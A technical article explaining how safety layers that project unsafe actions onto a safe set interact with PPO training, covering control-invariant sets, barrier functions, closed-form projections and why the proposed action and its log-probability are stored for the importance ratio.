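# Safety-layer action correction in PPO: projecting unsafe actions onto a safe set without breaking policy gradient updates

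## PPO and the place of a safety layer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller acts on a system, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to increase later rewards. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) is one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms in robotics, simulation and language model training. On physical equipment, some of the actions a controller tries can do damage, such as letting a data centre overheat or exceeding the torque a robot arm's joints tolerate. Engineers therefore often put a safety layer between the learning algorithm and the equipment to check every action and replace unsafe ones before they take effect. This also alters the data from which PPO learns, and a careless implementation can train on the wrong signal without any visible error.

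At each time step the controller observes a state s and samples an action u from its policy π(u | s). The policy is a probability distribution over actions with adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network. The system then moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward r. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step after the first. Training adjusts θ to maximize the expected return, J(θ).

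For continuous actions such as a torque or a valve setting, the usual policy is Gaussian. A network maps the state to a mean μ, and the controller draws its action from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation σ. This randomness makes the controller explore. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) also treats σ as a function of the state, but much working code, including some in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), makes it a separate trainable parameter.

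### The policy gradient

To improve θ by gradient ascent one needs the gradient of J, and the obstacle is that nobody has a formula for how the system responds. A short manipulation gets round this. In a one-step problem the expected reward is the integral of π(u | s) R(u) over all actions. Only π depends on θ, and ∇π = π ∇log π, so

∇J(θ) = ∫ ∇π(u | s) R(u) du = E[ ∇log π(u | s) · R(u) ].

The right-hand side is an average over sampled actions, so a computer can estimate it by taking actions and recording the results. The factor ∇log π(u | s), called the score, is the direction in parameter space that makes the action u more probable. Multiplying it by the reward gives actions with higher rewards more weight in the update. The argument is nearly the same for many steps. The log-probability of a whole trajectory is a sum of policy terms and system terms, and the system terms drop out of the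 gradient because they do not contain θ. Each score then multiplies only the rewards that come after its action, because an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

For a Gaussian policy, the score with respect to the mean is (u − μ)/σ², so a rewarded action above the mean pulls the mean up. The score with respect to the standard deviation is ((u − μ)² − σ²)/σ³, so a rewarded action narrows the distribution if it is within one standard deviation of the mean and widens it if it is further out. Santana's description of positive returns as narrowing the distribution holds only in the first case.

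Raw returns make a noisy signal. If every action in some state earns between 100 and 101, each sampled action receives a large push upward, and the small differences that matter emerge only after averaging over many samples. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b(s), a number that may depend on the state but not on the action. This does no harm on average, because the score averages to zero:

E[ ∇log π(u | s) · b(s) ] = b(s) ∇∫ π(u | s) du = b(s) ∇1 = 0.

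Action probabilities sum to one for every θ, so the expected value of the score, ∇_θ log π_θ(u|s), is zero in each state. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state from the return therefore leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. The natural baseline is the value V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy. Subtracting V(s) from the expected return of taking action u in s gives the advantage A(s, u), and the policy gradient is the expected product of the score and the advantage.

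### Estimating the advantage

The true advantage is unknown, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict V(s). The simplest estimate compares the critic's prediction before and after a single step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

If δₜ is positive, the step went better than the critic predicted. This one-step estimate has low variance but inherits every error in the critic. Adding up all the rewards actually received until the end of the episode removes most of that dependence and brings back the noise. Generalised advantage estimation blends the two by summing the present and later δ's with shrinking weights:

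Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Code computes the sum backwards in time, as Âₜ = δₜ + γλ Âₜ₊₁, and restarts it at the end of each episode. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step estimate, and λ = 1 gives the observed return minus the critic's prediction. Bista's code uses λ = 0.95. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* that, because the sum is cut off, all the weight meant for longer look-aheads falls on the longest one available near the end of an episode. A simple reweighting significantly improved results on Lunar Lander, a benchmark in which much of the reward arrives at the end.

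No action appears anywhere in these formulas. They use only states and rewards, so the estimated advantage always describes what the system really did.

### The PPO loop

A plain policy-gradient method uses each batch of data for one update and throws it away. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO to get several updates out of the same batch. Current implementations use the following loop.

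1. Run the current policy, π₀, for a fixed number of steps, often in many copies of the environment at once. Store the states, actions and rewards, and the log-probability log π₀(u | s) of every action.
2. Compute an advantage for each stored step, and normalise the advantages so that their scale stays stable.
3. Shuffle the batch, split it into minibatches, and take a gradient step on each. Repeat for several epochs, meaning full passes over the batch, and train the critic alongside.
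4. Discard the batch. The updated policy becomes the new π₀.

From the second gradient step onward, the policy under training is no longer the one that collected the data. PPO compensates with the importance ratio

ρ = π(u | s) / π₀(u | s) = exp( log π(u | s) − log π₀(u | s) ),

which is why it has to store log-probabilities. An action that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did counts for more, and an action it would choose less often counts for less. Ratios far from 1 make the updates erratic, so PPO limits them. Each sample contributes

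min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ),

where clip forces the ratio into the stated interval and ε is typically 0.2.

In a one-step problem where the reward equals the action, an old policy that is normal with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.5 has an average reward of 0.9. After a few gradient steps have moved the mean to 1.0, a stored action of 1.2 has advantage 0.3 and ratio exp(0.10) ≈ 1.11. This ratio is inside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2, so the sample contributes 1.11 × 0.3 ≈ 0.33 to the objective and its gradient still acts to raise the mean. A stored action of 1.6 has advantage 0.7 and ratio exp(0.26) ≈ 1.30. The minimum selects the clipped term, 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, because it is smaller than the unclipped 0.91. The clipped term is constant, so its gradient is zero and the sample no longer acts to raise the mean.

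The minimum deliberately makes the rule asymmetric, so PPO ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective. If the action 1.6 had a negative advantage, the unclipped term would be the smaller one, and its gradient would make the action less likely.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, which was negative because of one task, half cheetah. Much later, Döring and colleagues analysed PPO as ordinary policy-gradient ascent with organised reuse of samples. The first step of each cycle follows the true gradient, and later steps have a bias that grows at most in proportion to how far the parameters have moved since the data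 were collected. The proof assumes finitely many actions and a bounded score function, and a Gaussian policy has neither. For continuous control, the result therefore explains why PPO's update loop works but does not guarantee that it will.

### Between sampling and execution

The term "safety layer" goes back to *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), which placed a small optimisation problem on top of a policy network. Each time the network outputs an action, the layer searches for the smallest change that makes the action satisfy the constraints. Other authors call this a shield, a safety filter or a safeguard.

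At each step, the policy samples a proposed action u, and the safety layer P maps it to the executed action a = P(s, u), which is applied to the system. The executed action always lies in the safe set, the set of actions allowed in state s. P is a projection if it picks the safe action closest to u, which leaves u unchanged when it is already safe. Current work keeps this arrangement. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a shield minimally modifies the policy's nominal action, and the environment evolves under the modified action. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes the shield as external to the learning rule, so the designer can use it with any learning algorithm.

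That freedom holds for the equipment's safety, but PPO's updates require a choice between two actions. The advantage describes the consequences of the executed action, while the score and the importance ratio need the probability density of a particular action, which could be either the one the policy sampled or the corrected one. Dalal and colleagues did not face this choice in their experiments because they trained with DDPG, whose policy network outputs an action directly and has no density to evaluate. They noted that the layer could also be added, unchanged, to a probabilistic policy. Bista, discussing PPO with a safety filter for drones, warns that the logged action, its log-probability and the attribution of reward all need careful handling.

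The running example shows how much this choice matters. We keep the one-step problem and its original policy, with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.5, but now only actions up to 1 are safe, and the layer replaces anything larger with exactly 1. The limit is (1 − 0.9)/0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable exceeds that point with probability 0.421, so the layer corrects about 42% of proposed actions. The average reward falls from 0.9 to about 0.75.

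Suppose the policy proposes 1.4. The system executes 1.0 and returns a reward of 1.0, an advantage of about 0.25. The score with respect to the mean is (1.4 − 0.9)/0.25 = 2.0 for the proposed action and (1.0 − 0.9)/0.25 = 0.4 for the executed one. The same experience would move the policy five times as hard in one version of the code as in the other. Which of the two actions does the update need? (The proposed one, it turns out, provided the layer counts as part of the environment.)

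### Hard limits and average-cost limits

A safety layer enforces its constraint at every step, both during and after training. Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker requirement. In the standard formulation, a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must keep its expected total cost under a limit. Lagrangian methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight until the policy meets the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead restricts each policy update. CPO also involves a projection, but it projects the policy once per update, whereas a safety layer projects an action at every step.

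The running example shows the difference. Suppose each action above 1 has a cost of 1, and the expected cost may be at most 0.05. With the standard deviation fixed at 0.5, a policy meets this limit once its mean drops to about 0.18, but it still executes an unsafe action one time in twenty. That may be acceptable for an advertising system. Dalal and colleagues rejected CPO for their purposes because they needed safety in every state visited. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) likewise credits constrained-process methods with better average safety and contrasts them with shields that filter out unsafe proposed actions.

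Reward penalties are even weaker when nothing else enforces the limit. As Bista points out, an agent facing a penalty of −100 for a collision may still collide if it expects to earn more reward elsewhere. It also has to collide several times before it can learn anything from the penalty. Dalal and colleagues reported no violations during training with their layer, but that count excludes a preparatory phase in which they fitted the layer's model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Those episodes could end in a violation. In an industrial plant, existing logs would replace that phase.

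The stricter guarantee of a safety layer requires more prior knowledge. The layer needs a test that separates safe from unsafe actions before they take effect, whereas an average-cost method can work from costs observed afterward. The guarantee is only as reliable as that test.

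## Defining the safe set and computing the correction

To build a safety layer, an engineer has to decide which actions count as safe in each state, and then compute the safe action closest to an unsafe action the policy proposes. The computation is often a single formula, and most of the work goes into defining the safe set.

### Safe now and safe for ever

For example, suppose a car is driving towards a wall. The state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v. The action is an acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s², which the controller chooses every 0.1 seconds. The constraint is that d stays above zero.

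At 30 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the constraint holds, and it will still hold one step later even at full acceleration, because the car covers only about 2 m in that time. But the car needs v²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, so even under full braking it hits the wall at 10 m/s. A safety layer that checked only the next step would accept every action here and first intervene about 2 m from the wall.

The layer should instead keep the car in states from which it can still stop, those with d ≥ v²/10. This set of states is control-invariant: from every state in it, some available action leads to another state in it. In this case full braking always does. The safe actions are the ones whose next state lies in the set. At 20 m/s they are:

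| Distance to the wall | Safe accelerations (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 45 m | all |
| 42 m | 0 or less |
| 41 m | about −2.5 or less |
| 40 m | −5 only |
| 39 m | none |

A car that starts inside the set never reaches the last row, because every action the layer allows leaves at least one safe action for the next step. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, formally separate two requirements: a constraint that must hold at each step, and a set of actions that ensures the constraint holds at all later steps if the controller keeps choosing from it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out in *Safety Filtering While Training* that safety layers that only predict the next step do not meet the second, stronger requirement. Dalal and colleagues knew their own layer had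 this limitation, so they restricted their claim to physical systems in which a correction over one or a few steps is enough, and tightened the limits to leave room for inertia.

### Ways to construct the set

The cheapest construction needs no equations of motion. Dalal and colleagues take a safety signal c(s), such as a temperature, that must stay below a limit C, and predict its next value as

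c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

A small neural network outputs the vector g(s), which measures how strongly each component of the action affects the signal. Each constraint has its own network, fit by least squares on recorded states, actions and next states. An action is safe if g(s)ᵀa ≤ C − c(s), and checking this takes one pass through a network with ten hidden neurons plus a dot product.

The data must contain varied actions. When Dalal and colleagues held one random action fixed for each whole episode, the prediction error fell but the safety layer performed worse, so a low validation error is weak evidence of a good layer. The method guarantees safety only to the extent that its one-step prediction is accurate. The formula also leaves out changes that the action does not cause, so with a = 0 it predicts that the signal will not change, which is wrong for a coasting car.

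Control barrier functions build the look-ahead into the inequality. The designer supplies a model of the form ds/dt = f(s) + G(s)a, in which the action enters linearly, and a function h(s) that is positive inside the permitted region and zero on its edge. The condition on the action is

∇h(s)ᵀ( f(s) + G(s)a ) + k h(s) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes. h can fall quickly far from the edge of the region but must not fall on the edge itself. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, state that a controller keeps the system in the region if it satisfies the condition and its output does not change too abruptly with the state. Each constraint adds one linear inequality per step.

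For the car, h = d − v²/10 turns the condition into a ≤ −5 + 5kh/v. At 20 m/s, k = 1 per second forbids acceleration at distances of 60 m or less, while k = 10 forbids it only at 42 m or less. A larger k therefore interferes less, but the guarantee assumes that the controller adjusts its action continuously, and a digital controller holds each action for a whole step. With k = 20, the condition permits full acceleration at 42 m, and one step later the car has 39.98 m left but needs 42.03 m to stop. Mestres and colleagues point to modified conditions that keep the guarantee between samples.

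Finding h is the hard part. The distance d does not work by itself because its rate of change, −v, does not include the acceleration, so the inequality would not constrain the action. Goel (2026), in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, addresses this problem for a point mass steering around circular obstacles by using a condition on the second derivative of h. The function must also leave at least one action within the actuators' limits in every permitted state, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that barrier functions do not ensure this.

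A designer can also compute the invariant set in advance. At each step, the safety layer then checks that the model's predicted next state lies in the set for every disturbance within a known bound. The guarantee covers all future time but is only as reliable as the model and the bound. The check is quick once the set has a simple description, but computing the set is slow. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, note that the computation scales poorly with the number of state variables and often yields a set that is much too small.

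One method defines the safe set by simulation instead of an explicit formula. It needs exact, deterministic dynamics, a small region around an equilibrium in which a simple controller provably keeps the system, and a backup policy that steers towards that region. For a car, the backup policy could be full braking and the region standstill. At each step, the software simulates the backup policy for a time T. The states from which the policy reaches the region within T without violating a constraint form an invariant set. The current action must satisfy one linear inequality for each checked instant of the simulated trajectory and one for its end. Inside the set, the backup policy's action always satisfies these inequalities, so a safe action exists even with actuator limits. A longer T enlarges the set but adds inequalities. Yun and colleagues trained the backup policy by reinforcement learning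 and reported 100% safety on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, a size at which earlier methods with guarantees struggle.

Without using a model, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a critic to estimate the worst harm that will follow an action even if the controller then behaves as safely as possible. They accept the action if the estimate is below zero by a chosen margin. On a walking task, a simulated humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom stayed safe in 99.95% of cases and kept 97% of the return it earned without the filter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the learned estimate is not a formal certificate.

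A model predictive safety filter replaces the ready-made set with a plan. At each step it solves

minimise ‖a₀ − u‖² over a₀, …, a_{H−1},

subject to every predicted state satisfying the constraints and the last one lying in a terminal set, a small invariant region with a known controller. The layer executes a₀ and plans again at the next step. Recursive feasibility follows from a simple argument. The rest of the old plan, extended by one action of the terminal controller, is a valid plan for the next step. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use a robust version, which also needs a bound on the model's error and replaces each predicted state by the set of all states that the error could produce.

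The filter needs less computation in advance than the other model-based constructions but more during operation, because each step requires an optimisation over H actions. A short plan also shrinks the permitted region. If the plan must bring the car to a stop within two seconds, the car can never drive faster than 10 m/s, however far away the wall is.

### The closest safe action

Given the safe set, the projection is the solution of

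P(s, u) = argmin ½‖a − u‖² over all a in the safe set.

Suppose the set is a single linear inequality, gᵀa ≤ b. If u satisfies it, the answer is u. If not, the closest safe action lies on the boundary gᵀa = b, and the shortest way there runs straight along −g, since any sideways movement adds length without bringing the boundary nearer. So a = u − ηg for some number η > 0. Putting this into gᵀa = b gives gᵀu − η‖g‖² = b, and both cases fit into one formula:

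η = max( 0, (gᵀu − b)/‖g‖² ),  a = u − ηg.

The number η is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. In the running example, g = 1 and b = 1, so a proposed action of 1.4 gives η = 0.4 and an executed action of 1.0.

In two dimensions, the correction can change both components. Let the limit be a₁ + 2a₂ ≤ 2 and the proposal u = (2, 1). Then gᵀu = 4 and ‖g‖² = 5, so η = (4 − 2)/5 = 0.4 and a = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (1, 2) = (1.6, 0.2). This action lies on the limit, 0.89 away from the proposal. Lowering only the second component would give (2, 0), which is also safe but 1.0 away.

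Which safe action is closest depends on the units of the action's components. If one component is a thrust in newtons and another an angle in radians, Euclidean distance combines unlike quantities. Mestres and colleagues therefore allow a weighting matrix R in the distance, which changes the correction to a = u − ηR⁻¹g, with gᵀR⁻¹g in place of ‖g‖².

Dalal and colleagues introduced this closed form into deep reinforcement learning, with b = C − c(s) from their learned model. They kept it to one formula by assuming that at most one constraint is active (holds with equality at the corrected action). This assumption is often reasonable for an agent that avoids walls, since usually only one wall is close.

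They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent sets the velocity of a ball, which must follow a moving target without leaving the unit interval or cube. In the other two, it fires the thrusters of a spaceship to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. The layer enforced tighter limits than those used to count violations. The ball had to stay between 0.1 and 0.9, and the spaceship at least 0.05 from the walls of a corridor of width 1. With the layer, no violations occurred in any of the ten random seeds per task. Without it, agents penalized near the boundary still committed many violations at all six margins tried, and no agent learned the spaceship tasks.

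These results support combining the model, projection and margin on slow, simple systems, but they do not show that the model alone would be enough. Part of the learning advantage comes from the tasks, where every violation ended the episode and made the spaceship's distant reward even rarer. The agents trained with DDPG, so the experiments do not provide evidence about PPO's updates.

With several constraints, Dalal and colleagues compute η for each and apply the correction with the largest η. This can select the wrong constraint, because η depends on how each constraint is scaled. Suppose the running example's limit is coded as 10a ≤ 10, alongside a looser limit a ≤ 1.2. For the proposed action 1.4, η is 0.04 for the tight limit and 0.2 for the loose one, so the rule changes the action to 1.2, which is still unsafe. Comparing η‖g‖, the distance each correction moves the action, selects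 the right constraint whenever only one is active.

### Several constraints

Actuator limits belong inside the projection, because clipping the action afterwards can undo the correction. For example, an actuator limit might add the requirement a₂ ≥ 0.5 to the two-dimensional example. The proposal (2, 1) satisfies this requirement and breaks only the original limit, but the corrected action (1.6, 0.2) breaks the new one. Clipping the second component up to 0.5 gives (1.6, 0.5), which breaks the original limit again. The closest action that satisfies both limits is (1, 0.5).

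The opposite mistake is to make too many limits hold with equality. If the new requirement is a₂ ≤ 0.9 instead, the proposal breaks both limits. Moving it to the point where both hold with equality gives (0.2, 0.9), which is safe but 1.80 away from the proposal. The closest safe action is still (1.6, 0.2), which is about half as far away.

Goel gives a test that detects both errors. It treats all the violated inequalities as equalities and solves for the action and its multipliers. The resulting action is the exact projection if and only if it satisfies every constraint and no multiplier is negative. The test requires the violated constraints' gradients to be linearly independent. At (0.2, 0.9), the multiplier of the second limit is −3.5, so the result is not the exact projection.

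When it fails, the program can try other combinations. With m action components, at most m constraints are needed to determine the solution, so the program can find it by solving the same small linear system for every set of up to m constraints and keeping the result that passes. With three components, there are 26 such sets for five constraints and 20,876 for fifty. In Goel's simulation, which had two obstacles and two action components, this procedure averaged 17 microseconds per step, compared with 658 for a standard quadratic-program solver, and the two results agreed to within 10⁻⁷.

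These differences matter because PPO needs many steps. In *CALOS*, Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) trained a quadrotor controller with PPO for about a billion steps in 4,096 parallel simulations, and corrected the torque at every step by enumerating 26 sets. A billion corrections run one after another would take more than a week at 658 microseconds each, but less than five hours at 17 microseconds.

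Mestres and colleagues save work differently, by first trying the set of constraints that were active at the previous step. Checking whether the resulting solution is correct takes little computation, so a wrong guess slows the program but doesn't make the action unsafe. For three quadrotors with 54 collision constraints and 18 input limits, the program called the solver at only 112 of 2,000 steps and ran 6.7 times faster on average. They also used the method in PPO training with 4,096 parallel environments, where it saved more time as the number of obstacles grew. PPO samples actions randomly, so its proposals jump from step to step, and the previous active set is probably wrong more often than with a smooth controller. For problems without a usable guess, they found enumeration faster with many action components and few constraints, and the solver faster with few components and many constraints.

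Larger problems need iterative methods that run in batches on a GPU. Projecting onto one linear inequality takes little computation, and *Dykstra-type* algorithms combine such projections to project onto the whole set. *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recommends these algorithms because they scale well on GPUs. *ENFORCE* (2025), a layer for nonlinear constraints, solves a linear system. The computation grows with the cube of the number of constraints, but training remains efficient with up to a few hundred. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two sets that are easy to project onto. For 1,024 problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints each, its network and projection together took 13 milliseconds, while a general solver on the same GPU took 137. With ten times as many variables and constraints, the times were 0.28 and 19.4 seconds.

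Whether an iterative method returns a safe action after finitely many steps depends on the method. Πnet's result satisfies the equality constraints but may slightly violate the inequalities, so a safety layer built on it should tighten its limits by the solver's tolerance. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) presents an iteration in which every intermediate result is already safe, so stopping early only leaves the action somewhat further from the proposal than necessary. The method works for ellipsoidal safe sets, and the policy and layer together fit into about 36 KiB of flash memory on a microcontroller.

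### Non-convex and empty safe sets

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the safe set is closed and convex, exactly one safe action is closest to the proposal, and a small change in the proposal causes only a small change in the executed action. When an obstacle is straight ahead, steering left or right is safe, but the average of the two hits the obstacle, so the safe set is not convex and both properties fail. A tiny change in the proposal can then switch the executed action from one side to the other, and a numerical solver may settle on the worse side.

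The usual solution is an inner approximation, a convex set that lies within the true safe set. Gros and colleagues note that it may be needed where the exact set is too hard to compute. In the example, the layer would allow only one side of the obstacle. The approximation excludes every unsafe action but also some safe ones, which can lower the return.

A learned projection can handle the safe set's original shape but loses the guarantee. *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) trains one on 100,000 state-action pairs from a random policy. On two robot navigation tasks, the resulting agents were more conservative than those of competing methods and earned less reward, in some cases much less. The training labels only recorded whether an action led to an immediate violation, so the method can also miss actions that lead to a violation later, as in the example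 of the car and the wall.

If no safe action exists, the projection has no solution. A strong gust, an error in the model or a badly chosen starting state can all bring this about, and the program still has to output something. The common remedy is a slack variable ξ ≥ 0, which loosens the limit at a price w:

minimise ½‖a − u‖² + wξ, subject to gᵀa ≤ b + ξ.

This problem always has a solution, with or without actuator limits. But the layer can now violate the safety constraint by accepting a penalty, and the proof that the system stays in the invariant set no longer applies at any step where ξ is positive.

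The form and size of the penalty determine how often that happens. With the linear penalty above, ξ stays at zero as long as a safe action exists and w is at least as large as the multiplier η of the hard constraint. In the running example, η = u − 1 for unsafe proposals. A Gaussian policy's proposals are unbounded, so no fixed w is large enough for all of them. With w = 1, the layer turns a proposal of 2.2 into 1.2, although the safe action 1.0 was available, and about 1.4% of all proposals still exceed the limit after correction. Clipping proposals to a finite range before the projection allows a w that is always large enough. With a quadratic penalty, ½wξ², every corrected action exceeds the limit slightly, even when w is large. With w = 100, the layer turns a proposal of 1.4 into 1.004.

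When violation is unavoidable, the better aim is to do as little harm as possible. Zhang and colleagues train a network to minimise the size of the correction plus λ times the predicted violation. In this case, the action that exactly minimises the sum has a predicted violation within D²/λ of the lowest possible, where D is the greatest distance between two available actions. For the car, D is 10, so λ = 1,000 keeps the excess to at most 0.1. The bound doesn't account for the trained network's errors, which can add to this excess. In their tests, a humanoid that was pushed hard gave up its balance and fell away from a nearby person.

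Cesareo and colleagues chose a much weaker fallback. If no torque meets all the constraints, their layer applies the uncorrected proposal within the motors' limits. Their tests never triggered this fallback, yet the quadrotor rolled to 99.9° against a limit of 60° when it started far from its path. A solvable projection therefore doesn't guarantee safety. One possible explanation for the violation is that their optimisation problem contains no torque limits, so it may accept corrections that the motors cannot deliver.

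In simulation, many empty safe sets come from the reset at the start of an episode. A random starting state can satisfy every constraint and still leave no safe action, as with the car at 30 m. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues run the safety filter once on each candidate state and draw again until the filter finds a solution.

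## Which action to record, and what happens to the importance ratio

The program should execute the corrected action a but store the proposed action u and its log-probability. Everything that PPO later computes from the policy's density, including the score and the importance ratio, then refers to u. The reward and the next state come from the system, so they reflect a. The record for each step is

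(s, u, log π₀(u | s), r(s, a), s′), with a = P(s, u).

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make this a requirement for on-policy methods such as PPO, which learn only from data the current policy collected. The program can also log *a* for later inspection, as long as *a* never enters the policy loss.

Programmers can break the rule by accident because standard descriptions of PPO don't distinguish the sampled action from the action the system receives, which are the same when there is no safety layer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines the ratio using the probability of "the sampled action" and writes that action as aₜ, the usual symbol for the action the system receives.

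### The layer as part of the environment

The simplest justification counts the safety layer as part of the environment. This filtered environment accepts any proposed action, applies P internally, and returns a reward and a next state. Its reward function and transition probabilities are

r̃(s, u) = r(s, P(s, u)),  p̃(s′ | s, u) = p(s′ | s, P(s, u)).

This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the action is u. The policy has a normal density over u, so the policy gradient theorem applies unchanged. In a one-step problem the gradient is

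∇J(θ) = E[ ∇log π(u | s) · r(s, P(s, u)) ].

P appears only inside the reward, which does not contain θ, so we don't have to differentiate P. The formula holds even if P's output jumps from one side of an obstacle to the other, or if P picks a replacement action at random. For random replacements, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) gives the altered reward and transition functions as averages over the distribution of replacement actions.

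For the critic to predict returns well, the layer's output should also depend only on s and u. A predictive filter that falls back on an earlier plan breaks this condition, because s does not include the stored plan. Full observed returns still give an unbiased gradient, but the critic's predictions get worse, and the usual advantage estimates rely on them.

In code, the layer can be a wrapper around the environment's step function. A PPO implementation that stores its own samples then needs no modification to record u. Actuator limits often work this way already. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) describes the usual practice at the time, which was to clip sampled actions to the permitted range before execution and estimate the gradient as if they had not been clipped. Clipping to a range is a projection onto a box, so that practice follows the recording rule. Anyone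 adding a layer to a library should still check that its data collection code sends the clipped action to the environment and stores the unclipped one in the buffer.

### The density of the executed action

One can also leave the environment unchanged and treat the policy and the layer together as a single safe policy, whose actions are the executed ones. These actions have no ordinary density. In the running example, 42% of the probability sits at exactly a = 1, and the rest is spread out below 1. With two action components and a circular safe set, the corrected actions all land on the circle, which has no area. Gros and colleagues call such a density "Dirac-like", after the Dirac delta, an idealised spike with no width and an area of one. The score therefore has no ordinary definition on the boundary.

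Gros and colleagues nevertheless prove, as their Proposition 2, that the gradient of the safe policy's return is

∇J = E[ ∇log π(u | s) · A(s, a) ],

where A is the advantage under the safe policy. The score belongs to the proposed action and the advantage to the executed one.

Their proof replaces the projection with a smooth approximation. If the constraints are qᵢ(s, a) ≤ 0, the approximation is

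P_τ(s, u) = argmin ½‖a − u‖² − τ Σ log(−qᵢ(s, a)).

The logarithmic term becomes infinitely large at the boundary, so the action always stays slightly inside. As τ goes to zero, P_τ approaches the exact projection. In the running example the function to minimise is ½(a − u)² − τ log(1 − a), and setting its derivative to zero gives

u = a + τ/(1 − a).

With τ = 0.01, a proposal of 1.4 becomes 0.9764 and a proposal of 1.6 becomes 0.9838. The exact projection would turn both into 1. Because the approximation keeps them apart, u can be recovered from a, and the executed action has an ordinary density:

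π_τ(a | s) = π(u | s) · du/da = π(u | s) · ( 1 + τ/(1 − a)² ).

At a = 0.9764 the factor in brackets is about 19, which is the spike beginning to form. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log π_τ(a | s) = log π(u | s) + log( 1 + τ/(1 − a)² ).

The last term depends on the layer, not on θ, so it drops out of the gradient. The score of the executed action 0.9764 therefore equals the score of the proposal, 2.0. As τ shrinks, du/da grows without limit but still doesn't affect the gradient, and in the limit the formula becomes Proposition 2. With several action components, the determinant of a matrix of derivatives replaces du/da and drops out for the same reason.

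The proof assumes that the active constraints have linearly independent gradients and that the projection problem satisfies a second-order condition that makes its solution a well-isolated minimum. These assumptions make P_τ locally invertible. The proof also takes the limit inside the expectation without stating when this is allowed. The result holds despite both limitations, because the filtered-environment argument gives the same formula without requiring a smooth or invertible layer.

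Both arguments require P to be independent of θ once u is given. Gros and colleagues extend the proposition to predictive layers whose objective contains further costs, as long as those costs do not depend on θ. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' general filter can violate this condition because its objective may compare several planned actions, not just the first, with the actions the policy would choose in the predicted states. A change in θ then alters the correction even when u stays the same, and the formula omits that effect.

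Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compared the two ways of drawing the boundary between policy and environment. They proved that both produce identical parameter updates at every iteration, given a stochastic policy, a critic for V(s) and generalised advantage estimation. Their experiments on four control tasks agreed with this, using A2C, a policy gradient method without PPO's ratio and clipping. Their theory doesn't cover the ratio and clipping either, but the result extends to them. The ratio depends only on the density of u, and the clipped objective depends only on the ratio and the advantage, so the ratio, advantage and clipped objective are the same in both cases.

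That fix for the ratio does not work when a deterministic controller supplies the action without using u. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops those steps from the policy loss. This is valid in its setting because the state alone triggers the takeover, whereas a projection also depends on the proposal.

### Wrong choices in the running example

Suppose the policy proposes 1.6 and the system executes 1.0. A few gradient steps later, the mean has moved from 0.9 to 1.0, with the standard deviation still 0.5. The ratio depends on which action the program inserts into each density:

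| New policy's density at | Old policy's density at | Ratio before any update | Ratio with the mean at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | u | 1 | 1.30 |
| a | a | 1 | 1.02 |
| a | u | 2.61 | 2.66 |

The correct ratio is 1.30, the same as without a safety layer. The executed action lies 0.1 from the old mean and exactly on the new one, so using it in both the numerator and the denominator gives exp(0.1²/0.5) = exp(0.02) ≈ 1.02.

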